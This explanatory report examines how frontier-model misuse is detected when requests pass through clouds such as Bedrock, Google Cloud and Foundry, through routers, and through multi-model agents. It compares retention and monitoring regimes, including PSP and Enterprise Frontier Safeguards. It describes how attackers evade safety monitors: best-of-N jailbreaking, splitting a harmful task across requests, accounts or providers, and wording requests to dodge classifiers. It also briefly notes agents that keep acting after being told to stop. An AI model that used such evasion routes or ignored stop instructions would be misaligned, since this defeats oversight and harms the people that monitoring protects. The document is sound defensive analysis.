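# Detecting AI misuse when models are reached through clouds, routers and multi-model agents

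## How a request reaches a frontier model, and who can read it

Misuse detection means finding people who use an AI model to do harm, for example to break into computer systems or get help with a weapon. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called developers. Customers usually send requests over the internet to a machine that runs the model, rather than receiving a copy of it. Whoever operates the machines along the way can read, refuse or record those requests.

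In the early years of commercial access, the company that could read a request was usually the model's developer. Many requests now pass through another company first. A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, sells access to models alongside storage and servers. A router takes requests through one interface and forwards each to one of many models. People also increasingly give whole tasks to agents, which are programs that call models repeatedly until the work is finished. An agent sometimes calls models from several developers.

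An employee of a small firm might ask a coding assistant to check which machines on a list run an outdated version of a login program. System administrators routinely need this information, but an intruder choosing a target needs it too and could ask in the same words. Telling the two apart requires knowing who is asking and what else that person has asked for.

### Directly to the developer

The company that builds and runs the coding assistant is the operator. It opens an account with the developer and receives a key, a secret string that its software sends with every request. Encryption hides the text from the networks that carry it, but a model can only work on decrypted text, so the developer's servers hold the request unencrypted for at least as long as the model runs.

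The developer knows who the operator is because it bills them, but it does not automatically know which employee sent a request, because all the assistant's users share one key. An operator can narrow that gap with a safety identifier, a pseudonymous label for each end user, which lets the developer see that two requests came from the same person without learning their name. The label also allows more targeted enforcement, since revoking the key cuts off all the assistant's users, while the operator can suspend just one. If the employee uses the developer's own chat application, there is no operator, so the developer has both the text and the account and can close the account itself.

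### Through a cloud platform

The operator may already rent its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and prefer to buy its models there too. AWS sells Anthropic's Claude models to its enterprise customers through Bedrock, as Fortune (2026) notes. The request then takes a different path. According to AWS's *Data protection* documentation, as it stood in April 2026, the Bedrock team keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per developer in each region. The developer delivers its model, and AWS copies the developer's software into that account and runs it there. The developer cannot enter the account, so it has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and the model's answers. The employee's question reaches Claude without reaching Anthropic. (That was before Claude Fable 5 arrived later in the year with retention rules of its own.)

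On this route AWS holds the plain text, knows who pays and controls the customer's account. Anthropic may still know who the customer is. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), relaying a Reuters account of Anthropic's draft prospectus, reports that Amazon and Google collect payments on Anthropic's behalf, in some cases from customers who also have a contract with Anthropic. Anthropic also books the full price of cloud sales as its own revenue, because it considers itself the principal in the deal, setting the price and delivering the service. So a developer can have a contract with a customer and count the customer's spending as revenue without being able to read what the customer sends.

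This is Amazon's design, and Google and Microsoft may have built theirs differently. For Google's own Gemini models, the distinction partly disappears because Google is both the developer and the cloud platform.

A cloud platform may also be able to see more than any single developer. OpenAI's models went live on Bedrock in late April 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions, after Microsoft's licence to them stopped being exclusive. A firm that uses Claude and GPT models through one AWS account sends both sets of requests through the same company's platform, though this doesn't mean that AWS compares them.

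### Through a router

The best-known router, OpenRouter, offers access to more than 500 models and 80 providers through a single interface (Marks, 2026, *OpenRouter*). A programmer can switch models by changing a name in one line of code. With automatic routing, OpenRouter evaluates the prompt and picks a suitable model, which requires it to process the text. Fallback routing sends a request elsewhere when a provider fails, slows down or raises its price. For detection, this means that a brief outage can send two successive requests from the same task to different companies, even if nobody tried to split them.

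The router and the company running the chosen model therefore both handle the request in plain text. The router can link the request to an account holder, but the company running the model can single out the customer only if the router forwards a label that distinguishes them. The router can close one account, while the company running the model, without such a label, can only block the router as a whole.

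Some large companies will not let their data pass through an outside service. Marks suggests that this is one reason they choose LiteLLM, an open-source program that does similar forwarding on the customer's own machines. Because the customer runs the router, using it doesn't let any additional party read the requests.

The routes also combine. OpenRouter's providers include Bedrock and Google's Vertex service, so the employee's question can travel from the operator to OpenRouter to AWS. The text has then passed through three companies, but not through Anthropic, whose model answered it. Relays look similar from the outside, but they are unauthorised resellers that forward their customers' requests through fraudulent, shared or stolen accounts.

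### From a subagent inside a larger task

Suppose the employee makes a larger request, to review the security of all the company's servers and fix any problems. An orchestrator, a program usually driven by a model, divides the job among subagents, which are other model instances. One subagent gets the list of machines and an instruction to look for the old login program. A model wrote that instruction, which may include little about the employee's original purpose. The trace is the full record of the task, with every prompt, output and tool use in order.

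Traces can be very large. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the market research firm Sacra, the company reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a 21-hour search of biological datasets. That total, roughly 220,000 tokens per agent, is far more than a human reviewer could read. But all of the agents were Claude, so one company could in principle have held the whole record.

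Operators can use models from more than one developer. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, notes that the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot both offer models from several companies. Cursor has also built its own model on Kimi K2.5, which is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Requests to such a model go to whoever runs the copy, and Moonshot AI, which trained Kimi, need not receive any of them.

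If the orchestrator sends the planning to one developer's model and the scan to another's, each developer has the text of its own part, knows the operator's account and can stop only the part it serves. The operator can stop the whole task, and can assemble the trace if it keeps one.

### Checking, keeping and correlating

People use the word "monitoring" for three activities that need different things.

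The simplest way to detect misuse is to check a request as it passes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, describes several tools for this. A developer can prompt a language model to judge whether a text is harmful, or train a dedicated classifier, which can examine an answer while the main model is still producing it. Linear probes, which need less computation, are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Using a probe requires access to the running model, so a router cannot use one on a model that another company hosts. None of these tools requires the company to store the text after checking it.

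Keeping requests makes later review possible. Staff can look at what a classifier flagged, and the Forum gives the example of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where authorised employees assess content that the automatic system could not settle. Investigators can also search old logs for patterns that the live checks missed. But customers may not want anyone to retain their source code or medical records, so some ask for zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement under which the recipient discards prompts and outputs after processing the request. Sellers advertise ZDR, and Sacra mentions that the American hosting company Fireworks offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 on these terms. A classifier can still check and block requests under ZDR. Some records may also remain, because a company that charges by the token must at least know how many tokens to bill to which account.

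Correlation means linking separate requests to the same person, account or task and judging them together. Suppose the employee asks for the scan on Monday, then on Wednesday asks how the old login program fails, and on Friday asks for a script that triggers the failure. Each request could be innocent, and many people make similar ones. If the employee's goal is a break-in, this is decomposed misuse, which means pursuing a harmful goal through requests that look harmless individually.

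To connect a request made on Friday with a related one from Monday, a monitor needs some record of Monday's request and an identifier that marks the two as belonging together. The full text is the best record, but a summary or a running risk score could be enough. The identifier doesn't help if nothing from Monday was stored. If requests are stored without identifiers, any two could be related, and n requests form n(n−1)/2 possible pairs. That is about 500 billion pairs for one million requests, compared with 45 for ten requests that share an identifier. The text itself can sometimes link requests, for instance when the same unusual server name appears in two of them, but a careful attacker can avoid such repetition.

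When several companies hold parts of the record, they also need a shared identifier to connect them. An AWS account number and an OpenRouter account number may belong to the same firm, but no one can tell from the numbers alone.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can get around prompted classifiers by splitting a malicious prompt into steps that seem benign or by spreading it over different accounts. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests will miss a split prompt, and even one that keeps records will miss a prompt spread over several accounts if it links requests by account.

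### When the developer's interface was the single point of control

A developer that serves its own customers can do all three in one place. The Forum lists what the developer's detection systems may use: the query and the response, the conversation so far, and background such as the user's past interactions. Depending on what it finds, the developer can block an answer, end a session, send the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, tell the police. For customers with access to less restricted versions of a model, the Forum also discusses identity checks that make it hard to open many accounts, and alerts for logins from unexpected places.

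All this assumes that the text reaches the developer, that each account represents one person or organisation, that closing the account ends that party's access, and that enough of the task stays with one company for the pattern to show. These assumptions were never quite true. Operators pooled thousands of users under one key, and a determined person could open a second account or take half the task to a competitor. Still, anyone who wanted a particular developer's model had to go through that developer, which is no longer true when intermediaries also provide access.

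Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's report on the amended prospectus. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Enforcing the rules therefore costs Anthropic money, but the figure doesn't measure dangerous use, because a breach of commercial terms may harm no one but Anthropic and Sacra doesn't separate the two kinds of violation.

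### How much use passes through clouds and routers

The clearest figures are for Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, ahead of a planned stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud providers' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That is about $7.8 billion of the $16.286 billion total reported in Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). In the draft that Reuters obtained, Anthropic gave the share sold through Amazon and Google as 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share has hardly moved since the end of 2025, while the dollar amounts have grown several times over.

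These shares of money correspond only roughly to shares of requests, because prices differ between models and 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from subscriptions, which do not charge for each request. The company that took payment for a marketplace sale may not be the one whose machines ran the model. The other 52% includes operators with users of their own and may include routers, so some of that traffic comes from people Anthropic does not know.

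Anthropic's split between direct and cloud use cannot be used to estimate OpenAI's, because OpenAI reaches more than a billion people a week directly through ChatGPT, while Anthropic has concentrated on businesses, which often buy through a cloud they already use.

Marks reports that more than 8 million software developers relied on the router OpenRouter as of August 2026, and that the payments company Stripe had reportedly agreed to buy it for over $7 billion. OpenRouter publishes rankings by tokens processed. The most active application, the open-source agent OpenClaw, had used 20.4 trillion tokens by April 2026. OpenRouter cautions that token volume does not equate to requests, users or spending. The rankings also cover only OpenRouter's own traffic, so they do not show what share of all frontier-model use passes through it, and they exclude traffic through self-hosted programs like LiteLLM.

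About half of one leading developer's revenue therefore comes from sales made through another company, and on Bedrock that company also stands between the developer and the customers' data. Misuse may still be detected, since AWS may monitor what Anthropic cannot, and an operator with a full trace could know more than either. The open questions are which party, if any, still sees enough to detect misuse, and whether anything obliges that party to look.

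## What cloud platforms check, keep and pass to the developer

A cloud platform can sell another company's model in two ways. It can run the model itself, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock, or it can handle only sign-in and billing while the developer runs the model. The difference matters for misuse detection because whoever runs the model has the text of the prompts and responses. Customers may hardly notice the difference, since they log in with their cloud account and pay the cloud provider either way.

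Data-protection law calls a company that handles data on a customer's behalf a data processor, and identifying the processor is a quick way to tell who runs a service. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the processor for its own API, Claude Platform on AWS, the "Anthropic managed" version of Claude on Google Cloud, and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Amazon is the processor for Bedrock, and Google is the processor for the "Google managed" version. AWS sells Claude Fable 5.1 both ways, through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, but only Bedrock keeps customers' text from Anthropic (AWS, 2026).

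### What the developer can see

When Anthropic runs the model, it sees roughly what it would see from a direct customer. It applies the same retention policy to Claude Platform on AWS as to its own interface. It can check prompts and answers as they pass through, and if its safety systems flag a session, it may keep them for up to two years, even when the customer has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement.

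When the cloud runs the model, the developer sees much less, and on Bedrock Anthropic sees neither the text nor the logs. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* terms require customers to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and what they use Claude for. But Anthropic needs a reason to ask a particular customer, and it has few ways to find that reason without seeing the text.

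### How Bedrock looked for misuse before June 2026

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, its abuse detection was fully automated in April 2026. Classifiers assigned each prompt and answer a type of harm, such as incitement to violence, and a level of confidence. AWS wrote that it "may" run these classifiers, which left open how much of the traffic it checked. It used the scores to look for violations and recurring behaviour. It did not store the text, and none of its employees read it. AWS might also compile anonymised scores and share them with the models' developers.

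Scores can still be useful after the text is gone. If one account's requests repeatedly score high for malicious code, AWS has grounds to contact the customer. But a score records only the classifier's output at the time, and without the text nobody can check the request again with a better classifier. Three requests that look harmless separately but are harmful together would leave only three low scores. Anthropic would have learned even less, since anonymised scores might show that misuse of Claude was rising on Bedrock but not which customer was responsible.

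When AWS found a likely violation, it emailed the address on the customer's account to ask about the use. If the customer didn't answer or wouldn't comply, AWS could suspend the customer's access to Bedrock. For the coding assistant, that email would go to the operator, which may be the only company able to tell which employee sent the request.

Child sexual abuse images were an exception. AWS could detect them by hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. When it found a match, it blocked the request and could report it to the US clearing house for such cases.

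For everything else, AWS said in the support article *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it neither stored the data nor shared it with the developers.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On June 2, 2026, AWS amended the abuse detection and content retention passages of its customer contract, according to *AWS Service Terms*, ConductAtlas' record of changes to the contract.

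On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share one model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. AWS put Fable on Bedrock the same day and explained in its launch post that customers had to change a setting before using it. The new value, "provider_data_share", allowed Bedrock to keep prompts and answers and share them with Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention and human review. AWS warned that customers' data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

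Anthropic gave a different account in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, a help page from the same week. It wrote that the data Bedrock retained would stay in the customer's AWS environment. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, pointed out the discrepancy in a post for Securosis (2026) on June 10. He suggested that both accounts could be true if the text stayed in AWS's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there, but he noted that neither company had given customers a clear answer in writing.

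Three days after the launch, Fable became unavailable on Bedrock for an unrelated reason. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all access on June 12, citing a US export control directive. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30 and Fable returned the next day.

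AWS launched Fable 5.1 at the start of September with a new setting called "aws_review", described in an announcement preserved in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Under this setting, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, Amazon's own staff carry out the human review, and the developer receives nothing. IT Brief Australia reported that the old setting no longer shared data with developers either.

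According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), on September 2 AWS removed a reference to the data processing addendum that had governed transfers to Anthropic, but kept the requirement that customers opt in before AWS could send Anthropic their content. The terms therefore still covered a transfer that AWS no longer made.

By late November the rules also covered Fable 5.2, released on November 9. AWS's *Data retention* documentation calls provider_data_share a "legacy" mode and states that AWS does not share content with developers "today". Customers who chose this setting in June can keep it, and AWS will treat it like aws_review. AWS nevertheless recommends switching. A practical reason to switch is that the old setting still permits AWS to share content if it ever resumes the practice.

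It is still unclear whether any Bedrock customer's prompts reached Anthropic that summer. AWS announced in June that prompts would leave its boundary, but Anthropic wrote that they would stay with AWS. AWS's later assurance covers only the present.

### Anthropic's reason for keeping every request

Anthropic calls Fable, Mythos and their successors Covered Models, meaning Claude models that are substantially more capable than earlier ones and therefore riskier if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The retention rule applies on every platform that offers these six models. All other Claude models keep their existing terms.

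Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If a safeguard wrongly lets through one variation in 200, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. The successful request may look like an isolated mistake on its own, but the other 299 near-copies make the attack obvious.

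Anthropic's other examples are state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, in which intruders steal files and demand money for them. These campaigns consist of many different steps, and Anthropic argues that its classifiers can recognise them only by analysing the requests together.

The case for storing full text is stronger for espionage campaigns than for best-of-N jailbreaking. Counting each account's refused requests would expose someone who tries 300 variations, and doesn't require storing any text. But an espionage campaign might never trigger a refusal, because many of its steps resemble ordinary system administration. Only someone who could read the requests together would have a chance of noticing the pattern. Even then, keeping the text for 30 days may be too short to catch a patient attacker.

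Companies other than Anthropic could look for the same patterns if they had the text, an account to tie it to and good enough classifiers. AWS now does this on Bedrock.

### What Bedrock's customers objected to

Farris objected that customers had paid AWS to be a neutral party between them and the developer, and that AWS had given up that role. He did not object to looking for misuse. Regulated companies and European organisations sent their work through Bedrock because the developer never saw it. Without that guarantee, he wrote in Securosis, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

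He said Anthropic would become a sub-processor, a company that handles data on behalf of the main processor, so customers would have to amend contracts, update their records and re-examine the legal basis for each use. He also worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that can compel American companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

He also criticised how AWS introduced the change. Security teams had no warning. Anyone with a suitable key could turn on sharing for the whole account with a single command, and AWS logged that command under a different event source from the rest of Bedrock, so customers' monitoring tools might miss it. AWS offered a policy that blocks sharing across an organisation, but according to Farris it had not published the instructions when the model launched.

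Some customers agreed that the change defeated the purpose of using Bedrock. InfoQ quotes a German practitioner who called it "a deal breaker". Another commenter, who handled health data, had signed the agreement that US law requires for handling medical records with AWS, but had not signed one with Anthropic, and asked whether Anthropic would offer one for use through Bedrock. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, drawing on a report in The Verge, says that Microsoft restricted its employees from using Fable because of the retention policy, even though it was selling the model to customers.

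These reports show that customers were paying for the same feature that limited detection on Bedrock. They come from individual customers, so we can't tell from them how many left Bedrock or declined to use Fable.

The September change answered the objection about Anthropic, which no longer receives the text from Bedrock. But AWS still stores every Fable request, and its staff may read some of them. Like Anthropic, AWS is an American company, so the CLOUD Act still applies to these records, which AWS did not keep before Fable.

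AWS can still exempt some customers. Those eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero data retention (ZDR) for Fable until December 31, 2026. The programme is meant to move the monitoring to storage that the customer controls.

### What Bedrock keeps now

What AWS keeps depends on the model. For Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary Claude model, it keeps no prompts or answers, whichever setting the customer has chosen. For Fable, it keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days and runs "automated offline abuse detection", its term for checks on stored traffic after the model has answered.

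For OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. Eligible customers can ask for full zero data retention (ZDR). This rule does not apply to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

Take the employee's three requests again: Monday's scan, Wednesday's question and Friday's script. If a classifier flags only the script, the three models leave these records on Bedrock:

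| Model | What AWS still has on Saturday |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No prompts or answers |
| An OpenAI model under the flagged-traffic rule | Friday's request and answer |
| Claude Fable | All three requests and answers |

Keeping only flagged traffic exposes far less customer material, and it may be enough to investigate a user who makes one openly harmful request. This approach works poorly against decomposed misuse. If the employee words Friday's request carefully enough to avoid a flag, AWS keeps none of the week's traffic.

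Customers cannot avoid the Fable rule by choosing a stricter setting. Bedrock has four retention modes, which from strictest to most permissive are "none", "default", "aws_review" and "provider_data_share". A model works only if the customer's mode is at least as permissive as the model requires, so a company that sets "none" gets an error when it calls Fable. If the company chooses "aws_review", AWS still discards its requests to models that don't require retention.

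### Google Cloud

Google governs how data is handled for the version of Claude it runs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google, too, keeps more data for the most capable models.

Google runs automated classifiers on its ordinary generative AI services and may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if the classifiers detect suspicious activity. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract separate from the standard online terms, are exempt by default. By default, Google does not log prompts to other developers' ordinary models, according to Google Cloud's *Security controls* documentation. Google Cloud advises customers who use Claude to keep 30 days of logs themselves so that they can trace misuse by their own users.

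The rules are stricter for other developers' models that Google designates "Advanced AI". Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and someone authorised to bind the customer must consent once for each project. In August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, only Claude models were in this category and only Google ran automated tools on the logs. By November, Google Cloud had added OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, and it now says that "Google and Model Providers" analyse the logged data. If the tools flag a prompt, Google's employees may read it, contact the customer and, in severe cases, suspend access.

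A harmless-looking request sent to GPT Astra through Google therefore leaves a record for 30 days, while the same request through Bedrock would leave none under its rule for OpenAI's models. The developer and the risk are the same, so the difference comes only from the terms of sale.

Google has another arrangement for one of its own models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). It may log prompts and responses inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days and turn them into anonymised shingles, which are short overlapping pieces of text. Google doesn't specify their length. If each were three words long, the request "list servers running the old login program" would contain five, beginning with "list servers running" and "servers running the". Changing "list" to "show" would leave four of the five the same, so a computer could spot the near-copy without a person reading either request.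 This would work well for detecting best-of-N jailbreaking, but it would do little against the employee's three requests, which could share hardly any phrases.

Google has no right to have people read these logs for customers with a master agreement, but its staff may review flagged prompts from customers on the standard online terms.

### Microsoft Foundry

According to Microsoft, Anthropic operates Claude and is the data processor, while customers sign in, manage access and track their usage through Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

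According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service whether customers choose "Hosted on Azure" or "Hosted on Anthropic"; the choice only determines whose machines it uses. With Azure hosting, Anthropic stores retained content on Azure, including content its safety systems have flagged for its staff to review, but keeps classifier scores, identifiers and billing data on its own systems. That could let it follow an account's scores over time even where it has kept none of the text. Fable and Mythos are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

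Foundry also attaches an Anthropic reference number and an Azure reference number to each response. These are meant to help support staff at both companies find the same request, but an investigator could use them in the same way.

For models that Microsoft hosts itself, Microsoft is the data processor and does not share prompts with the developer. According to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), OpenAI's models on Azure also run under Microsoft's control, so European companies find them easier to approve. One practitioner said that a large Dutch bank does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry, partly because Claude had no European data zone there in July and partly because Anthropic remained the data processor even on Azure's machines.

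Customers may struggle to find out exactly what happens to their prompts. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, no single document fully describes retention for Claude in Foundry.

The main routes to Fable compare as follows:

| Route | Who runs Fable | Who holds the retained text | Who may examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS's automated systems and staff |
| Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google | Automated tools of Google and the developer; Google's staff |
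| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's automated systems and approved reviewers |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's automated systems and approved reviewers |

### Where the companies' accounts differ

Anthropic and the clouds agree that Fable requires data retention, but they describe its length differently. Anthropic specifies at least 30 days by default, then automatic deletion unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep the data. AWS and Google both specify up to 30 days, which would allow a cloud to delete everything after ten days, short of Anthropic's stated minimum.

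AWS is also inconsistent about which requests its staff may read. It says in its description of abuse detection that human review is limited to traffic a classifier has flagged, but says in its retention documentation that it may review data "on any request". The difference matters to a bank deciding whether to send confidential files, and to an investigator who wants to read the unflagged requests around a flagged one.

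Anthropic and AWS also describe their review controls separately. Anthropic promises that only a small set of approved reviewers can read retained conversations and that a tamper-proof log records each access. That passage makes no exception for Bedrock, but AWS's staff do the reviewing there, and customers cannot assume that they work under the same controls.

The largest disagreement is between Google Cloud, which tells customers they must enable sharing of their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, and Anthropic, which tells the same customers that retained data stays in Google Cloud. These statements could both be true if Anthropic's automated tools analyse the logs inside Google's systems. That would fit Google's statement that developers also deploy such tools. However, Google's sharing requirement names only the first versions of the two models and doesn't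 make clear what the tools send back to Anthropic.

That detail determines how much of a campaign Anthropic can follow. If the tools report suspicious accounts to Anthropic, it could compare them with accounts on its own interface, on Foundry and on Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic would still lose track of an attacker who moved part of the work to Bedrock. AWS would keep the prompts and answers from that part for up to 30 days if the attacker used Fable, but would have none to examine if the attacker used Opus 4.8.

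## Monitoring on records that the customer holds

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19, 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1. Both systems let the AI company assess a customer's requests as a group without keeping the text itself. The customer stores the prompts and answers, and software reads them and raises an alert if they form a suspicious pattern.

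In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example of a suspicious pattern. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Seeing both conversations together might help OpenAI detect a cyberattack.

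Anthropic had already made 30 days' retention a condition of using Fable. In a risk report that Axios quotes, it predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. About a week later, OpenAI declined to follow. EFS came less than two weeks after that. By then, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic had spent months working with eight members of a risk centre for large US banks on who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data.

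### How Private Safety Processing works

Suppose the coding assistant's operator has a ZDR agreement with OpenAI, and the employee sends Monday's scan, Wednesday's question and Friday's script to an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing safety systems check each interaction on its own. With PSP, the prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the operator controls, and OpenAI's automated systems also look there for patterns across related interactions.

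If the three requests together look like preparation for a break-in, the operator receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to enforce its rules. The operator can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review even under ZDR.

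PSP is also meant to catch agents that go wrong without a human attacker, for instance by continuing to act after the user has told them to stop. A single request might not reveal this, because the instruction and the later action can be far apart in the trace.

OpenAI also announced a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. By November, a page of its documentation called this "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", and the terms gave the customer less choice. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after written notice, and then to keep that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. No person reviews the logs unless the law requires it. OpenAI doesn't say on that page who holds the keys. In August it had promised that its staff would have no copy of the keys,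 but without one they could not carry out a legally required review unless the customer helped them.

Private Retention may also cover less than the whole record. For Responses and Decisions, two of the three interfaces that support it, OpenAI writes that it may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review. A sample can be used to estimate how common misuse is, but it is poorly suited to reassembling one person's task. If OpenAI independently kept each unflagged request with a probability of one in ten, the chance of keeping all three of the employee's requests would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. OpenAI gives no sampling rate there, so the real chance could be much higher.

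A third arrangement, Safety Retention, does allow people to read the text. OpenAI can impose it on specific customers when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but must notify them in writing first. OpenAI may then retain and review whatever its classifiers flag as a possible violation.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS works similarly up to the alert. Under Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep its activity data in its own cloud storage, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Automated systems analyse a "rolling window" of this traffic, adding new requests as the oldest drop out. They look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked the customer's credentials.

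When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the customer's security team can collect the case from its cloud storage or through an API, and can feed cases into the system that gathers its other security alerts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so the team must look up the conversations in its own records. A bank can therefore send a case to an analyst without sharing a client's confidential documents.

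A seven-day window would include the employee's scan, question and script, but a three-day window would drop Monday's scan before Friday's script arrived. Anthropic did not specify the window's length in its announcement. It ordinarily requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, but The Stack reports that EFS customers store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer can choose a period shorter than 30 days, it can also reduce the maximum length of campaign that the software could recognise.

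Who runs the software depends on how the customer buys Claude. Anthropic runs it on its own interface and on Claude Platform on AWS. Pogorelec reports that the cloud provider runs the safeguards on Bedrock and the Google-managed version, and that the data never leaves the provider's environment. When the public beta opened in November, Anthropic had not yet added Microsoft Foundry.

EFS would also change who may read Bedrock traffic. Under AWS's usual rule for Fable, AWS staff may review requests that a classifier flags. Pogorelec reports that under EFS neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations, so only the customer's staff can.

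Customers can adopt customer-owned storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review separately. A company that moves its storage but doesn't choose fully automated review presumably still allows Anthropic's reviewers to examine flagged conversations. An outsider who knows only that a company uses EFS therefore can't tell who may read the text.

EFS also limits what customers can do with Claude. According to Anthropic, its batch service does not accept new jobs under EFS, and its hosted agent service does not run. Some other features still work but fall outside the arrangement. For example, if an agent runs code in Anthropic's containers, Anthropic may hold the container's data for up to 30 days. The customer's storage may then lack part of the trace, such as files the agent created while running the employee's script.

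Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR. Anthropic had argued that checking each interaction and then discarding it was "not sufficient", but it accepted this for these customers for several months. It may have judged that large, known companies were less likely to attack anyone, though thieves could still use those companies' keys.

### What customer-held keys protect

Software can't find patterns in text it can't decrypt, so in both systems the customer has to let the automated monitor read the plain text, even if no employee of the developer can. The customer controls this access by holding the key. Usually, the monitor sends a request to the cloud's key service to decrypt each record, and the service checks the customer's rules and logs the request. The customer can see when the monitor read its data and can withdraw access.

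This control helps a bank that worries about Anthropic employees looking at its records, or about a break-in at OpenAI, but it also lets the customer interfere with the monitoring. Neither announcement explains what happens if a customer deletes last week's records or revokes the monitor's key. The developer could refuse further requests until the monitor can read the records again, but an attacker might already have finished.

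### Who learns of an alert

The two designs differ most in what the developer learns after the software has found something:

| | PSP with customer storage | EFS run by Anthropic | EFS on Bedrock or Google-managed Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the analysis | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS or Google |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case | A Safety Case |
| What the developer receives | Category and severity | No alert, as announced | No alert, as announced |
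| Whose staff can read the text | The customer's; OpenAI's if the customer shares it | The customer's, with fully automated review | The customer's |

When PSP appeared, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research summed up the disagreement for CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. That was a fair description in August, when Anthropic's only policy for Fable was its 30-day rule. EFS then went further than OpenAI's design by sending the alert to the customer as well.

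Anthropic may still learn of possible misuse without receiving a Safety Case. Under its older ZDR agreements, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. If it does the same under EFS, a run of suspicious scores could lead it to act against a customer. However, those scores come from checks on individual requests, so they would be least useful for detecting the decomposed misuse that EFS is supposed to find.

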